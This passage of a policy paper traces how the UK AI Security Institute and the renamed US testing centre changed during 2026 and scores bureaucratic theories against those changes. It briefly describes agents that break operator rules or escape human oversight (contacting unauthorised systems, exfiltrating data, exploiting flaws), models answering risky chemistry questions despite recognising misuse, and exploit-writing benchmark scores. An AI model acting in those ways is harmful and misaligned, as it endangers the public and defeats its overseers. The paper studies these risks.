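Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's findings. The pause was to last while the administration implemented the executive order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. The centre could continue testing and share its results within the government.

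The White House did not publicly adopt that explanation or offer another. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Secrecy would be reasonable for a report that described how to build a weapon or break into a network, but it is harder to see why comparisons of benchmark scores, which made up most of what the centre had published, should be secret.

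Despite the halt, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July. Officials may have lifted the halt by then, or made an exception for a Chinese model or a report with an ally, but nobody has said publicly which. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, so the July report does not seem to have marked a return to regular publication.

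Budd, a member of the president's party, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help other researchers and that the NSA and the centre could work together. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre shortly before the Journal's report.

### July and August 2026

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. The department gave no reason, though an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, became the centre's acting director while continuing to run NIST. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not named one as of September.

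The centre was also losing standing. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) noted that the White House had not named the centre among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific reasons for the changes of director, the deleted web page and the blocked reports, and wanted answers by 1 September. He also asked whether the centre would continue testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, which recent reports had left out.

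The June halt cannot explain that omission, because the centre's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro had no such results either and came out on 1 May, more than a month before the Journal's article. Someone had apparently decided by then to stop the tests or to keep their results private, although the action plan had asked for them. The letter also repeats press reports that the White House had forced out Fall as well as Burns, which conflicts with the department's statement that Fall's post was temporary.

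### A bill to put the centre into law

While the White House was restricting the centre, the House Science Committee backed a bill to give it a basis in law. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led an earlier attempt in 2024, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June. The committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0.

Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the body would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation and stay inside NIST. Its duties would closely match what it already did:

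- voluntary tests of American models, classified or unclassified, for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- evaluations of models from foreign adversaries, and comparisons with American ones
- work on safeguards against jailbreaks, tampering, theft of models and similar attacks
- support for NIST's laboratories in writing voluntary standards

The centre would have no power to regulate. Information that developers gave it would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and no government could use that information to regulate the company that supplied it. The centre could exchange information and staff with similar bodies abroad, except those in adversary countries, and its director would be included in any White House process on AI policy.

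The House Science Committee added work on standards for agents, on interpretability and on autonomous AI research, according to its *Full Committee Markup*. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, withdrew her proposal to assess risks to children.

Funding was the hardest question. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation, but appropriators would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that limited how much new spending the committee could authorise. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to keep working on the amount of funding.

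A statute would stop a secretary from closing the centre by announcement, but it would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, with no fixed term. Publication would be optional. The law would also expire five years after it took effect, possibly before the last year of authorised funding ended.

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, and no action after the committee's vote on 25 June. PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* still listed the bill as in committee in late August. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also drafted a much broader bill that would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license independent auditors of AI models. The draft would also override many state AI laws, a provision most Democrats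 found too broad.

### The US outcomes

Publication is the hardest function to classify. Until May 2026 the centre published more than it had in 2024, though mostly about Chinese models. The outcome below gives more weight to the reported order to stop publishing, because it reflects the centre's position in September. Societal-impact work counts as dropped. The centre tested two sets of Chinese models for propaganda, but those tests covered a small part of the old subject, and its later reports included no such tests.

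The table uses the same three grades of evidence as the British one.

| Function | Outcome by September 2026 | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | Expanded | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026; a larger TRAINS taskforce; other agencies to lead classified cyber tests | Strong for cyber; weak for chemical and biological weapons |
| Loss-of-control and alignment research | Narrowed | Christiano still there and research reportedly continuing, but no results on deception or self-replication in the four reports | Weak |
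| Safeguard testing | Kept | Jailbreak and hijacking tests of DeepSeek; a check of Kimi K3's safeguards | Moderate |
| Societal-impact work | Dropped | No stated role on bias or individual rights; propaganda tests absent from reports after December 2025 | Moderate |
| Guidelines and standards | Kept | Leadership of the agent initiative, still at the stage of consultation | Moderate |
| Access to unreleased models | Expanded, still voluntary | Three new agreements, earlier ones renegotiated, tests in classified settings | Strong |
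| Publication of results | Narrowed | The reported halt in June, with one joint report in July | Moderate |
| International cooperation | Narrowed | A joint test with the UK and technical papers from the international network, but no wider diplomatic role | Moderate |

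## Both bodies move closer to the head of government, July to December 2026

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, moved the UK institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. The US centre took its third name in three years, and unnamed officials described a plan to put some of its leaders under the White House.

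### The UK institute joins the Cabinet Office

Burnham's government set out its changes on 22 July in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which joins his staff to the core of the Cabinet Office. The new office contains an AI Taskforce, also new, which leads the government's work on AI strategy with help from an adviser to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy, the public sector's use of AI and the AI Security Institute.

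The transfer was part of the break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute from the start. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. Digital government, online safety and misinformation policy went to the culture department, so the institute's researchers who study political persuasion now work in a different department from the officials who deal with misinformation.

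Until July the institute came under the science secretary, most recently Liz Kendall. It now comes under the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who had a more junior post under Keir Starmer. According to Raconteur, a business magazine, he attends cabinet and holds the job jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. As a minister of state he ranks below a secretary of state, so the institute's minister is formally less senior than before, but he specialises in AI and works alongside the prime minister's staff.

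The government did not say in the fact sheet whether the institute's managers would answer to Narayan, to the new adviser or to the taskforce. It announced no change to the institute's budget either.

The transfer also went against Peter Kyle's 2024 promise to make the institute more independent of ministers. Burnham created an agency at arm's length from ministers in the same reorganisation, but it was for services such as civil service recruitment, pensions and government cars.

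### The warnings about reorganisation

Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government think tank, called the break-up a mistake. She warned that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, new computer systems and salary matching. The science department had only just recovered from its creation in 2023. She also doubted that moving AI to the centre would speed up its use in public services, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. Three departments would now have to coordinate work that one had done, and the AI minister's job was split between two of them.

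Dunlop's figure covers whole departments, and moving one institute should cost far less. The greater danger is losing staff who could earn more at an AI company. According to Raconteur, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, whose growth plan the previous government had adopted, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time.

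Grace Carter, who handles government affairs for the software company Elastic, told SC Magazine UK that being in the Cabinet Office gave the institute more direct influence over decisions that cut across departments (*How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*). But she worried about cyber security policy, which had gone to the culture department. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre depend on working closely together, but different parts of government now make policy on AI and on cyber security.

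The institute's published work so far shows no sign of the disruption Hogarth feared. After the transfer, the institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on safer cyber evaluations, issued guidance in October and wrote to Burnham in November. But only five months have passed, and departures among senior researchers could take longer to affect what the institute publishes.

### "Artificial intelligence" becomes "super intelligence"

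The American changes began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order was meant to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that agencies had to use "super intelligence" and the abbreviation SI in official documents and communications.

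Researchers usually keep the word "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but the US government now uses it for AI in general. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

Trump's stated reason was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Lawler (2026) wrote in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that politicians and executives also wanted a word without the bad associations because they feared a public backlash against AI and data centres. In a YouGov poll that week, 53 percent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence". Some AI companies told Lawler that they would use the new term when dealing with the government, while others did not expect it to spread further.

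Neither explanation involves the centre. At the same event, Trump announced a voluntary accord that could have affected its work more. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". A government testing body would be an obvious choice to check whether the companies kept their promises, but ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

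### The centre's third name

The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the weeks around the order. Reuters was using the new name by 12 October. NIST gives neither a date nor a legal instrument for the change on the centre's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so the exact date is unclear. Trump's order is the most likely basis. Howard Lutnick had announced the previous change of name himself in June 2025, along with a new list of duties.

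Replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the old name would have produced "Center for Super Intelligence Standards and Innovation". The official name also adds "Advancing" and puts innovation before standards, a choice that keeps the abbreviation close to the old one. The new order might reflect a preference for innovation, but the convenient abbreviation explains it just as well.

The centre's duties stayed the same. In late November NIST still listed those that Lutnick had set in June 2025, including tests for "demonstrable risks" and opposition to foreign regulation, with "SI" in place of "AI". *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a page published by the centre's partner Purdue University, still has the old version of the mission's opening sentence, which describes the centre as industry's main contact. That version differs from the new one only in the centre's name and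 the abbreviation.

Other agencies changed their language at the same time:

- NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's general page on AI. Staff last edited it on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. It still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name.
- The National Security Agency's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, the name that NSA (2026) used in a press release of 20 October.
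- The Pentagon announced on 13 November that it had renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate.
- NIST (2026) issued a new draft of its guide to attacks on machine learning systems on 9 November, with "SI" throughout the announcement.

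NIST even applied the new term to a past event. On 14 May, a NIST scientist and a member of the centre's staff presented slides at a workshop on *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). NIST titled its November report on the workshop *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

The third name is therefore weak evidence about what the administration wanted from the centre. The same order changed the terms used by weapons buyers, code-breakers and measurement scientists, so it cannot show what the administration thought of any one of them. Lutnick's renaming in 2025 is better evidence, because it applied only to this body and came with new duties.

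### The reported move to the White House

The order and the new name are public, but the change in the centre's reporting line is known only from journalists' unnamed sources.

The Information, a technology news site, first reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information cited a White House official and did not name the three.

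The official said the reason was that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official gave a slightly different account, saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Commerce appointed a director and lost him within days. Each account reflects well on the official's own side, but both imply that the White House was already involved in running the centre before October.

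Poor coordination is a believable reason for the move. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model" and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who see it first. Officials making these decisions need test results quickly, and Reuters described the centre as part of the framework for testing models before deployment. But poor coordination does not explain why the centre's leaders had to report to someone else, since Commerce could have sent the results sooner.

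On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) published a second account, carried by ABC News. Two former government officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The AP did not say which office, or whether anyone had physically moved. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect people who still worked there.

The two accounts agree on the direction of the change. The October account relies on serving officials and the November account on former ones. Together they do not establish that the October plan went ahead in full. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Its statement mentioned a new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

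### Less independence or more influence

Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions on serious matters such as bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped the government would leave such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

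This worry has a precedent in June, when Cairncross, one of the two men who would supervise the three officials, reportedly helped to order the halt to the centre's public reports. An informal arrangement would also leave no written record of who may edit or block a finding.

But the halt came while the centre formally reported only to Commerce. Its place in NIST had not protected its right to publish, so it had little independence left to lose in October. The arrangement fits Terry Moe's account of why presidents centralise.

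Others expected the centre to benefit, arguing that a closer link to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is stronger. Senior officials had made the year's largest decisions about AI models with little input from the centre, and people who work for Kratsios and Cairncross may have a better chance of being heard. More money would still need approval from Congress, and nobody has reported an increase since the change.

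As the centre gains influence, it could also become less useful for testing. It is so small that three senior people are hard to replace, and they will have less time to run tests if they are busy briefing the White House.

In October Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. The centre's findings could now reach the president through Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross or Clayton, and those four may disagree about what to do with them.

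### A chemistry test under three names

Some of the centre's projects continued while its name and superiors changed. The best-documented is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the centre built with the data company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) traces the project to a research agreement announced in February 2025, when the body was still the AI Safety Institute and its survival was in doubt. Scale published the benchmark on 28 October 2026, after the centre had become CAISI and then CAISSI.

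DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds. Experts selected them, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise. The new questions are ambiguous, because the same procedure might produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

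The test measures uplift, or how much a model could help a novice. It also compares the model's judgement of how dangerous a question is with that of experts. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly.

The results on safeguards are more worrying. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was. Even when a model recognised that an answer might be misused, it usually gave the answer. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

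The government chose chemistry as the first subject, according to Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell. The centre's mandate had included testing whether AI models could help with chemical weapons under all three of its names. The project provides public evidence that the centre kept doing this work, where there had been little before.

However, DualChem is an easy test of continuity, because the agreement was with an outside company that had its own reasons to finish, and few people in either party object to testing for chemical weapons. A project on discrimination would have been a harder test. Also, Scale presented the results, not the centre.

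### Publication, independence and access

The UK institute kept publishing results for named models after its move, including three OpenAI models on 1 December. By then, NIST's news list showed no evaluation of a named model under the CAISSI name. The centre's page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the reported halt. The assessment's title still uses the name CAISI, so the centre probably wrote it before October. Together with the report on Kimi K3, the assessment suggests that the halt was applied less strictly to Chinese models.

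The centre still published guidance. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the NSA and CISA, two of the agencies to which Trump's June order had assigned the classified cyber tests. The ten voluntary practices cover how developers should prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report an incident.

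The subject is what the three agencies call an "SI control incident", which they define as an occasion when an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or escape human oversight, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. NSA's examples include contacting unauthorised systems, moving sensitive data and exploiting security flaws to gain access. Because the definition excludes agents that an attacker has hijacked, it comes much closer to loss of control than anything in the centre's reports on Chinese models. The agencies also recommended that developers share information about incidents publicly. Four months earlier, officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its own reports.

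NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's newest publication on 24 November, a draft on how to measure uplift, which is the same effect that DualChem measures. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

No law protects either body's independence. Burnham could restrict the UK institute's reports as easily as Trump's officials restricted the centre's, but nobody has reported that he has tried. Hogarth criticised the reorganisation under his own name, whereas the Americans who described the centre's new arrangement feared repercussions for their former colleagues. The British public learned of the transfer from the government and could see which department had taken responsibility.

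The UK institute has more visible access to its head of government than the US centre does. Burnham published the institute's November letter and drew on it in his own call for global action. The US centre's advice may be just as influential in private, but there is no public example of its influence yet.

In early December 2026 the two bodies stood as follows.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
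| Name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Host | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Link to the head of government | Announced in July: in the prime minister's department, with a minister for AI who attends cabinet | Reported by unnamed officials: an informal line to a White House office |
| Leadership | Ian Hogarth as chair | No permanent director; the head of NIST was acting director |
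| Yearly budget | £66 million, with possible new money from the latest Budget | $10 million |
| Recent publications | Test results for named models, guidance and research | Guidance and a draft on methods |
| Basis in law | None | None; a House committee had approved a bill in June |

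## How well the theories predicted what survived

Neither family of theories clearly predicted better than the other. Across eight functions in two countries, the organisational-interest forecasts were right eight times and wrong twice, and the political-control forecasts were right seven times and wrong twice. The remaining forecasts are undecided. Evidence about who made each decision, and when, distinguishes the theories better than these counts do.

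### The scores

A forecast is a hit if the function ended in the predicted category. It is a miss if the function survived where the theory implied a cut, if it shrank where the theory implied survival, or if a specific predicted change did not happen. It is undecided if the evidence for the outcome is weak, or if the direction was right but the category was wrong, for example when a function grew but the theory predicted it would stay the same.

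New evidence weakens the case for one of the outcomes, that the US centre narrowed what it published. By 9 June 2026, officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on AI models. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed two weeks later. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the centre also published a score for GLM-5.3, a model released in August.

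The centre has therefore published two reports and a score in under five months, compared with three reports in the seven months to May. Officials may have stopped only reports on American models, or made exceptions for Chinese ones. Either way, the evidence that the centre publishes less than before is now weak, so the row is undecided for both theories.

| Function | UK outcome | Organisational interest, UK | Political control, UK | US outcome | Organisational interest, US | Political control, US |
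|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | Expanded | Hit | Hit | Expanded | Hit | Undecided |
| Loss-of-control and alignment research | Expanded | Undecided | Undecided | Narrowed (weak evidence) | Undecided | Undecided |
| Safeguard testing | Expanded | Undecided | Hit | Kept | Hit | Hit |
| Societal-impact work | Narrowed | Hit | Miss | Dropped | Undecided | Hit |
| Guidelines and standards | Expanded modestly (weak evidence) | Undecided | Undecided | Kept | Hit | Hit |
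| Access to unreleased models | Expanded, still voluntary | Hit | Miss | Expanded, still voluntary | Hit | Undecided |
| Publication of results | Expanded | Miss | Undecided | Narrowed (weak evidence) | Undecided | Undecided |
| International cooperation | Kept | Miss | Hit | Narrowed | Hit | Hit |
| Hits, misses, undecided | | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 3 | | 5, 0, 3 | 4, 0, 4 |

The political-control theory's prediction about the British institute's access was wrong, even though access grew. Given Labour's stated aims, the theory implied that company promises would become legal duties, but two years later no such duty exists.

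### Scoring the doubtful rows the other way

Several rows depend on a judgement that another reader could reasonably make differently.

| Change to the scoring | Organisational interest: hits, misses, undecided | Political control: hits, misses, undecided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 2, 6 | 7, 2, 7 |
| Every undecided row is a hit | 14, 2, 0 | 14, 2, 0 |
| Every undecided row is a miss | 8, 8, 0 | 7, 9, 0 |
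| Only survival or shrinkage matters | 11, 2, 3 | 12, 1, 3 |
| Growth in British access is enough for a hit | 8, 2, 6 | 8, 1, 7 |
| British cooperation narrowed | 9, 1, 6 | 6, 3, 7 |
| US societal-impact work narrowed | 9, 2, 5 | 6, 2, 8 |
| US publication expanded | 8, 3, 5 | 7, 3, 6 |

The organisational forecast gains most if British cooperation and American societal-impact work both count as narrowed, which gives it a lead of ten hits to five. British cooperation could count as narrowed because the international network adopted a narrower purpose when it was renamed, though the UK institute also gained partners outside the network. The case for the American work is that the US centre tested two sets of Chinese models for propaganda, but such tests were a small part of the old subject.

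The theories did slightly better overall than a simple forecast in December 2024 that every function would survive in both countries would have done. Counting only survival or shrinkage, the simple forecast would have had ten hits, three misses and three undecided rows, while the theories had eleven and twelve hits. In Britain, it would have done as well as political control and slightly better than organisational interest, though it would have missed the narrowing of societal-impact work. The theories were more useful in the US, where both identified societal-impact work and international cooperation as the functions most at risk.

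### Where the forecasts agreed

Both families of theories implied that misuse testing would survive, because staff, developers, security agencies and elected leaders all wanted it. Its survival therefore provides no evidence about whose wishes mattered. The end of American work on bias provides none either, because that work had weak support inside the centre and open opponents in the new administration.

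The two forecasts differed on only three of the sixteen rows, all British. Organisational interest implied that the UK institute would narrow its societal-impact work, publications and international cooperation. Political control implied that all three would survive, and two of them did.

The organisational theory's success in predicting what happened to societal-impact work is also less convincing than it looks. The forecast was based partly on how few senior researchers worked on the subject, but Christopher Summerfield, who led it, became one of the institute's two research directors. Staff kept studying persuasion, voters and jobs. Work on bias disappeared from view, but a minister had excluded that topic by name.

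The theory of political control failed to predict the result, even though a politician appears to have brought it about. The forecast was wrong because it relied on Labour's manifesto and ministerial statements to predict what its ministers would do. The timing makes it hard to defend the forecast by saying that Labour's aims had since changed. On 13 January 2025 the government accepted a recommendation to expand research on societal resilience, and a month later it ruled out work on bias. No public document from the weeks between sets out a new aim.

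The organisational forecast wrongly predicted that the British institute would publish less about named models to protect its access. Instead, the institute published more results for named models while signing wider agreements. This suggests that the forecast rested on a mistaken assumption about developers, who evidently tolerated the publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute in their own documents with finding flaws. A theory of reputation can explain this in hindsight, on the grounds that visible expertise attracts partners, but the ranking of audiences drawn up for 2024 implied the opposite.

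### Who kept loss-of-control research going

Both forecasts had British loss-of-control research surviving, so the outcome alone cannot separate them. They differ over who would keep it going.

Staff seem to have set the direction of the institute's alignment work. The institute published a research agenda on alignment within three months of the press release that had left it out, and the work continued under two prime ministers and at least three responsible ministers. Researchers also found supporters outside their own government. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* records a $1 million partnership on alignment, signed with the UK institute in July 2025. A theory based on staff interests would predict this, because a programme with many funders is harder for one minister to cancel.

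Ministers paid for most of the UK institute and could have stopped its research. Peter Kyle, the science secretary who renamed it, told Parliament that the institute would be critical to dealing with risks from the models themselves. The most likely explanation is that ministers allowed the research and scientists decided what to study.

The US centre offers a partial comparison. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, worked there throughout, yet its public reports contain little on deception or self-replication by AI models. Staff conviction was therefore not enough to produce a visible research programme. The comparison doesn't show what else was needed, because the centre had a different host, different political leaders and far less money than the UK institute, and each of these differences would have made such research less likely.

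### American standards and the order to stop publishing

The survival of American standards work has two good explanations. NIST would have defended its traditional work, and Howard Lutnick had praised NIST's voluntary standards before he ran the Commerce Department. The two explanations are hard to separate because the agency and its new political head wanted the same thing.

Elected leaders decided what to remove from the guidance, and NIST decided how to organise new work. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its risk framework. NIST divided the standards for AI agents between the centre and one of its older laboratories.

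The October 2026 guidance on agents that escape human oversight is more revealing. Lutnick had left loss of control out of the centre's mandate, but the subject returned as a list of voluntary practices for developers, the kind of document NIST is best at producing. This fits the organisational view that a new unit takes on the habits of its host agency. However, the National Security Agency helped write the guidance, and the White House had already asked for research on keeping AI under control, so it was not an act of defiance.

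The reported halt to publication gives political control its clearest support. According to the press reports, White House officials ordered the halt only weeks after the centre had published a detailed comparison of models. Political control predicted that the White House would decide more of what the centre published, whereas organisational interest implied that the centre itself would choose to say less about named models, to avoid upsetting developers and security agencies. Political control also predicted that the change would come within a year of the inauguration, but the order came after more than sixteen months.

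Later events fit both theories to some extent. By late 2026 the centre was publishing guidance and a draft on methods, as the organisational forecast had implied, along with assessments of Chinese models. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 was favourable, although an administration that only wanted to advertise American superiority had better results to choose from. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable openly available model at its release. In the centre's tests it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about six months older, overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, about four months older, at hacking.

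### When the changes came

If elected leaders decide an agency's work, the agency should change after a change of government, as happened in Washington. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and Lutnick renamed the centre and rewrote its duties 134 days later, within the six months that political control implied. The centre's first evaluation of Chinese models, a clear change in its published work, came out eight months after the inauguration.

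The British dates fit badly. Keir Starmer's government had been in office for seven months when it renamed the institute. The forecast was that major changes would follow the promised AI law, in late 2025 at the earliest, and the government has still not passed that law. The renaming came 25 days after Trump's inauguration, so it followed the American change of government much more closely than the British one.

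Andy Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, the month he became prime minister, which shows how little protection it had. Its research and publications still carried on much as before.

A theory built around electoral turnover explains little of what happened to the American centre in 2026. The same president was in office when it lost two directors, reached agreements with three developers and was reportedly ordered to stop publishing. Disputes inside the administration and the arrival of models that could carry out serious cyber-attacks explain more.

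### Imitation between allies

The timing of Britain's renaming suggests that it was responding to Washington. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain turned away from AI safety to align with new American priorities.

Britain could have been responding to American political hostility to the word "safety", though it cannot have copied the new American name, because the US institute still had its old one. Earlier that month, a Republican congressman had proposed removing "safety" from the US institute's name, and the vice-president had just attacked the word in Paris. American influence explains the date and vocabulary of the British renaming better than either family of theories does. It explains less about the work, since the UK institute expanded the loss-of-control research that Lutnick left out and kept closer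 ties with other countries.

The removal of the word "safety" is better documented for the international network. *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the network's members agreed in December 2025 to drop the word from its title after calls led by the UK. The UK had already made the same change at home. The head of the South Korean institute told Yoo that the aim was to realign priorities with rapid changes in AI.

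If imitation were strong, the governments that accepted a new name for their shared network should also have renamed their own institutes. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore did not. Australia founded its institute in November 2025, after both renamings, and chose the original name, according to a list of the network's members published by the Japan AI Safety Institute.

Local conditions may explain some of these decisions. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute, so a minister there could not have changed the name as easily as Kyle or Lutnick did. The institute also kept its name after South Korea elected a president from the opposition party in June 2025. Apparently, a new government does not rename such a body unless it has some reason to dislike the old name.

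### Developers, officials and scientists

AI companies wanted testing to continue and had asked Congress to make the US centre permanent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, attributes the UK institute's early access to trust built with the leading developers. It adds that no other independent body has achieved such access, but the US centre has also tested unreleased models.

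This support helps to explain why access, misuse testing and safeguard testing survived, but it does not explain the cuts. No public evidence shows that a developer asked Britain to exclude bias from its institute's work. OpenAI had called for a stronger American centre shortly before news of the publication halt. The Trump administration also acted against a leading developer, blocking two of Anthropic's models and treating the company as a supply chain risk.

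Companies do not seem to have cared whether an institute had "safety" in its name either. In 2026 Canada's AI minister said the Canadian institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report on them, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. The institute also signed a memorandum on safety research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian developer.

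The influence of individual officials and scientists is a more serious rival explanation, at least in Britain. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the institute impressed people in the industry with its start-up habits and its recruits from leading laboratories. A comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office put the institute's staff at roughly 200 or more in September 2025, including 90 specialists, with a target of 300. The senior scientists and the chair stayed on while ministers changed, and the work they cared about grew. But a theory based on organisational essence already assumes that senior staff shape the work, so this evidence supports that theory as much as it counts against it.

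The American record limits how much of what survived can be explained by individual leaders. At least five people headed the centre or its predecessor in under two years: Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February 2025; Austin Mayron, whom the Cabinet Office table lists as director and whose tenure falls between her departure and the upheavals of 2026; Collin Burns, who lasted four days; Chris Fall; and Arvind Raman, the acting director. Testing grew despite the turnover, so it did not depend on any one director.

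### The rise in models' cyber abilities

A fourth rival explanation, which doesn't depend on any theory of bureaucracy, is that models became much better at hacking, so governments wanted more security testing and would have funded it whatever the institutes were called.

Japan provides the best test, because its institute kept both its name and a broad mandate. Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), an official overview dated July, describes a body shared by twelve ministries and five research or technology organisations. Its scope includes social impact, governance and data, and it has working groups on health care and robotics. One of its three teams deals with security. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 people at the institute, some of them on loan, far fewer than at its British counterpart.

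In October 2026 this institute measured how well models could write attack code. It used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model submits its code to a tool that runs it and checks what the code achieved. Scores go from 0 to 16, and the top score requires the attacker to run code of their choice. Each model had one attempt at each task and up to 300 exchanges with the system.

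On 2 October the institute reported that this ability had spread only to a limited extent among openly available models. It then tested the newer GLM-5.3, which averaged 0.61 points, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. At first this seemed to confirm the report. The testers then read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had not called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the test system handled the models' reasoning and reran both models.

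| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the most serious level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |

The institute published the new figures on 30 October, 28 days after its more reassuring report. 日本時事新聞 explains that the results do not show that GLM-5.3 can break into a real browser, because the tests ran V8 without the surrounding protections. The flaws were also already public, so the model may have seen solutions during training. The US centre had published a higher score for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, about 9.8, but had counted the best of three attempts.

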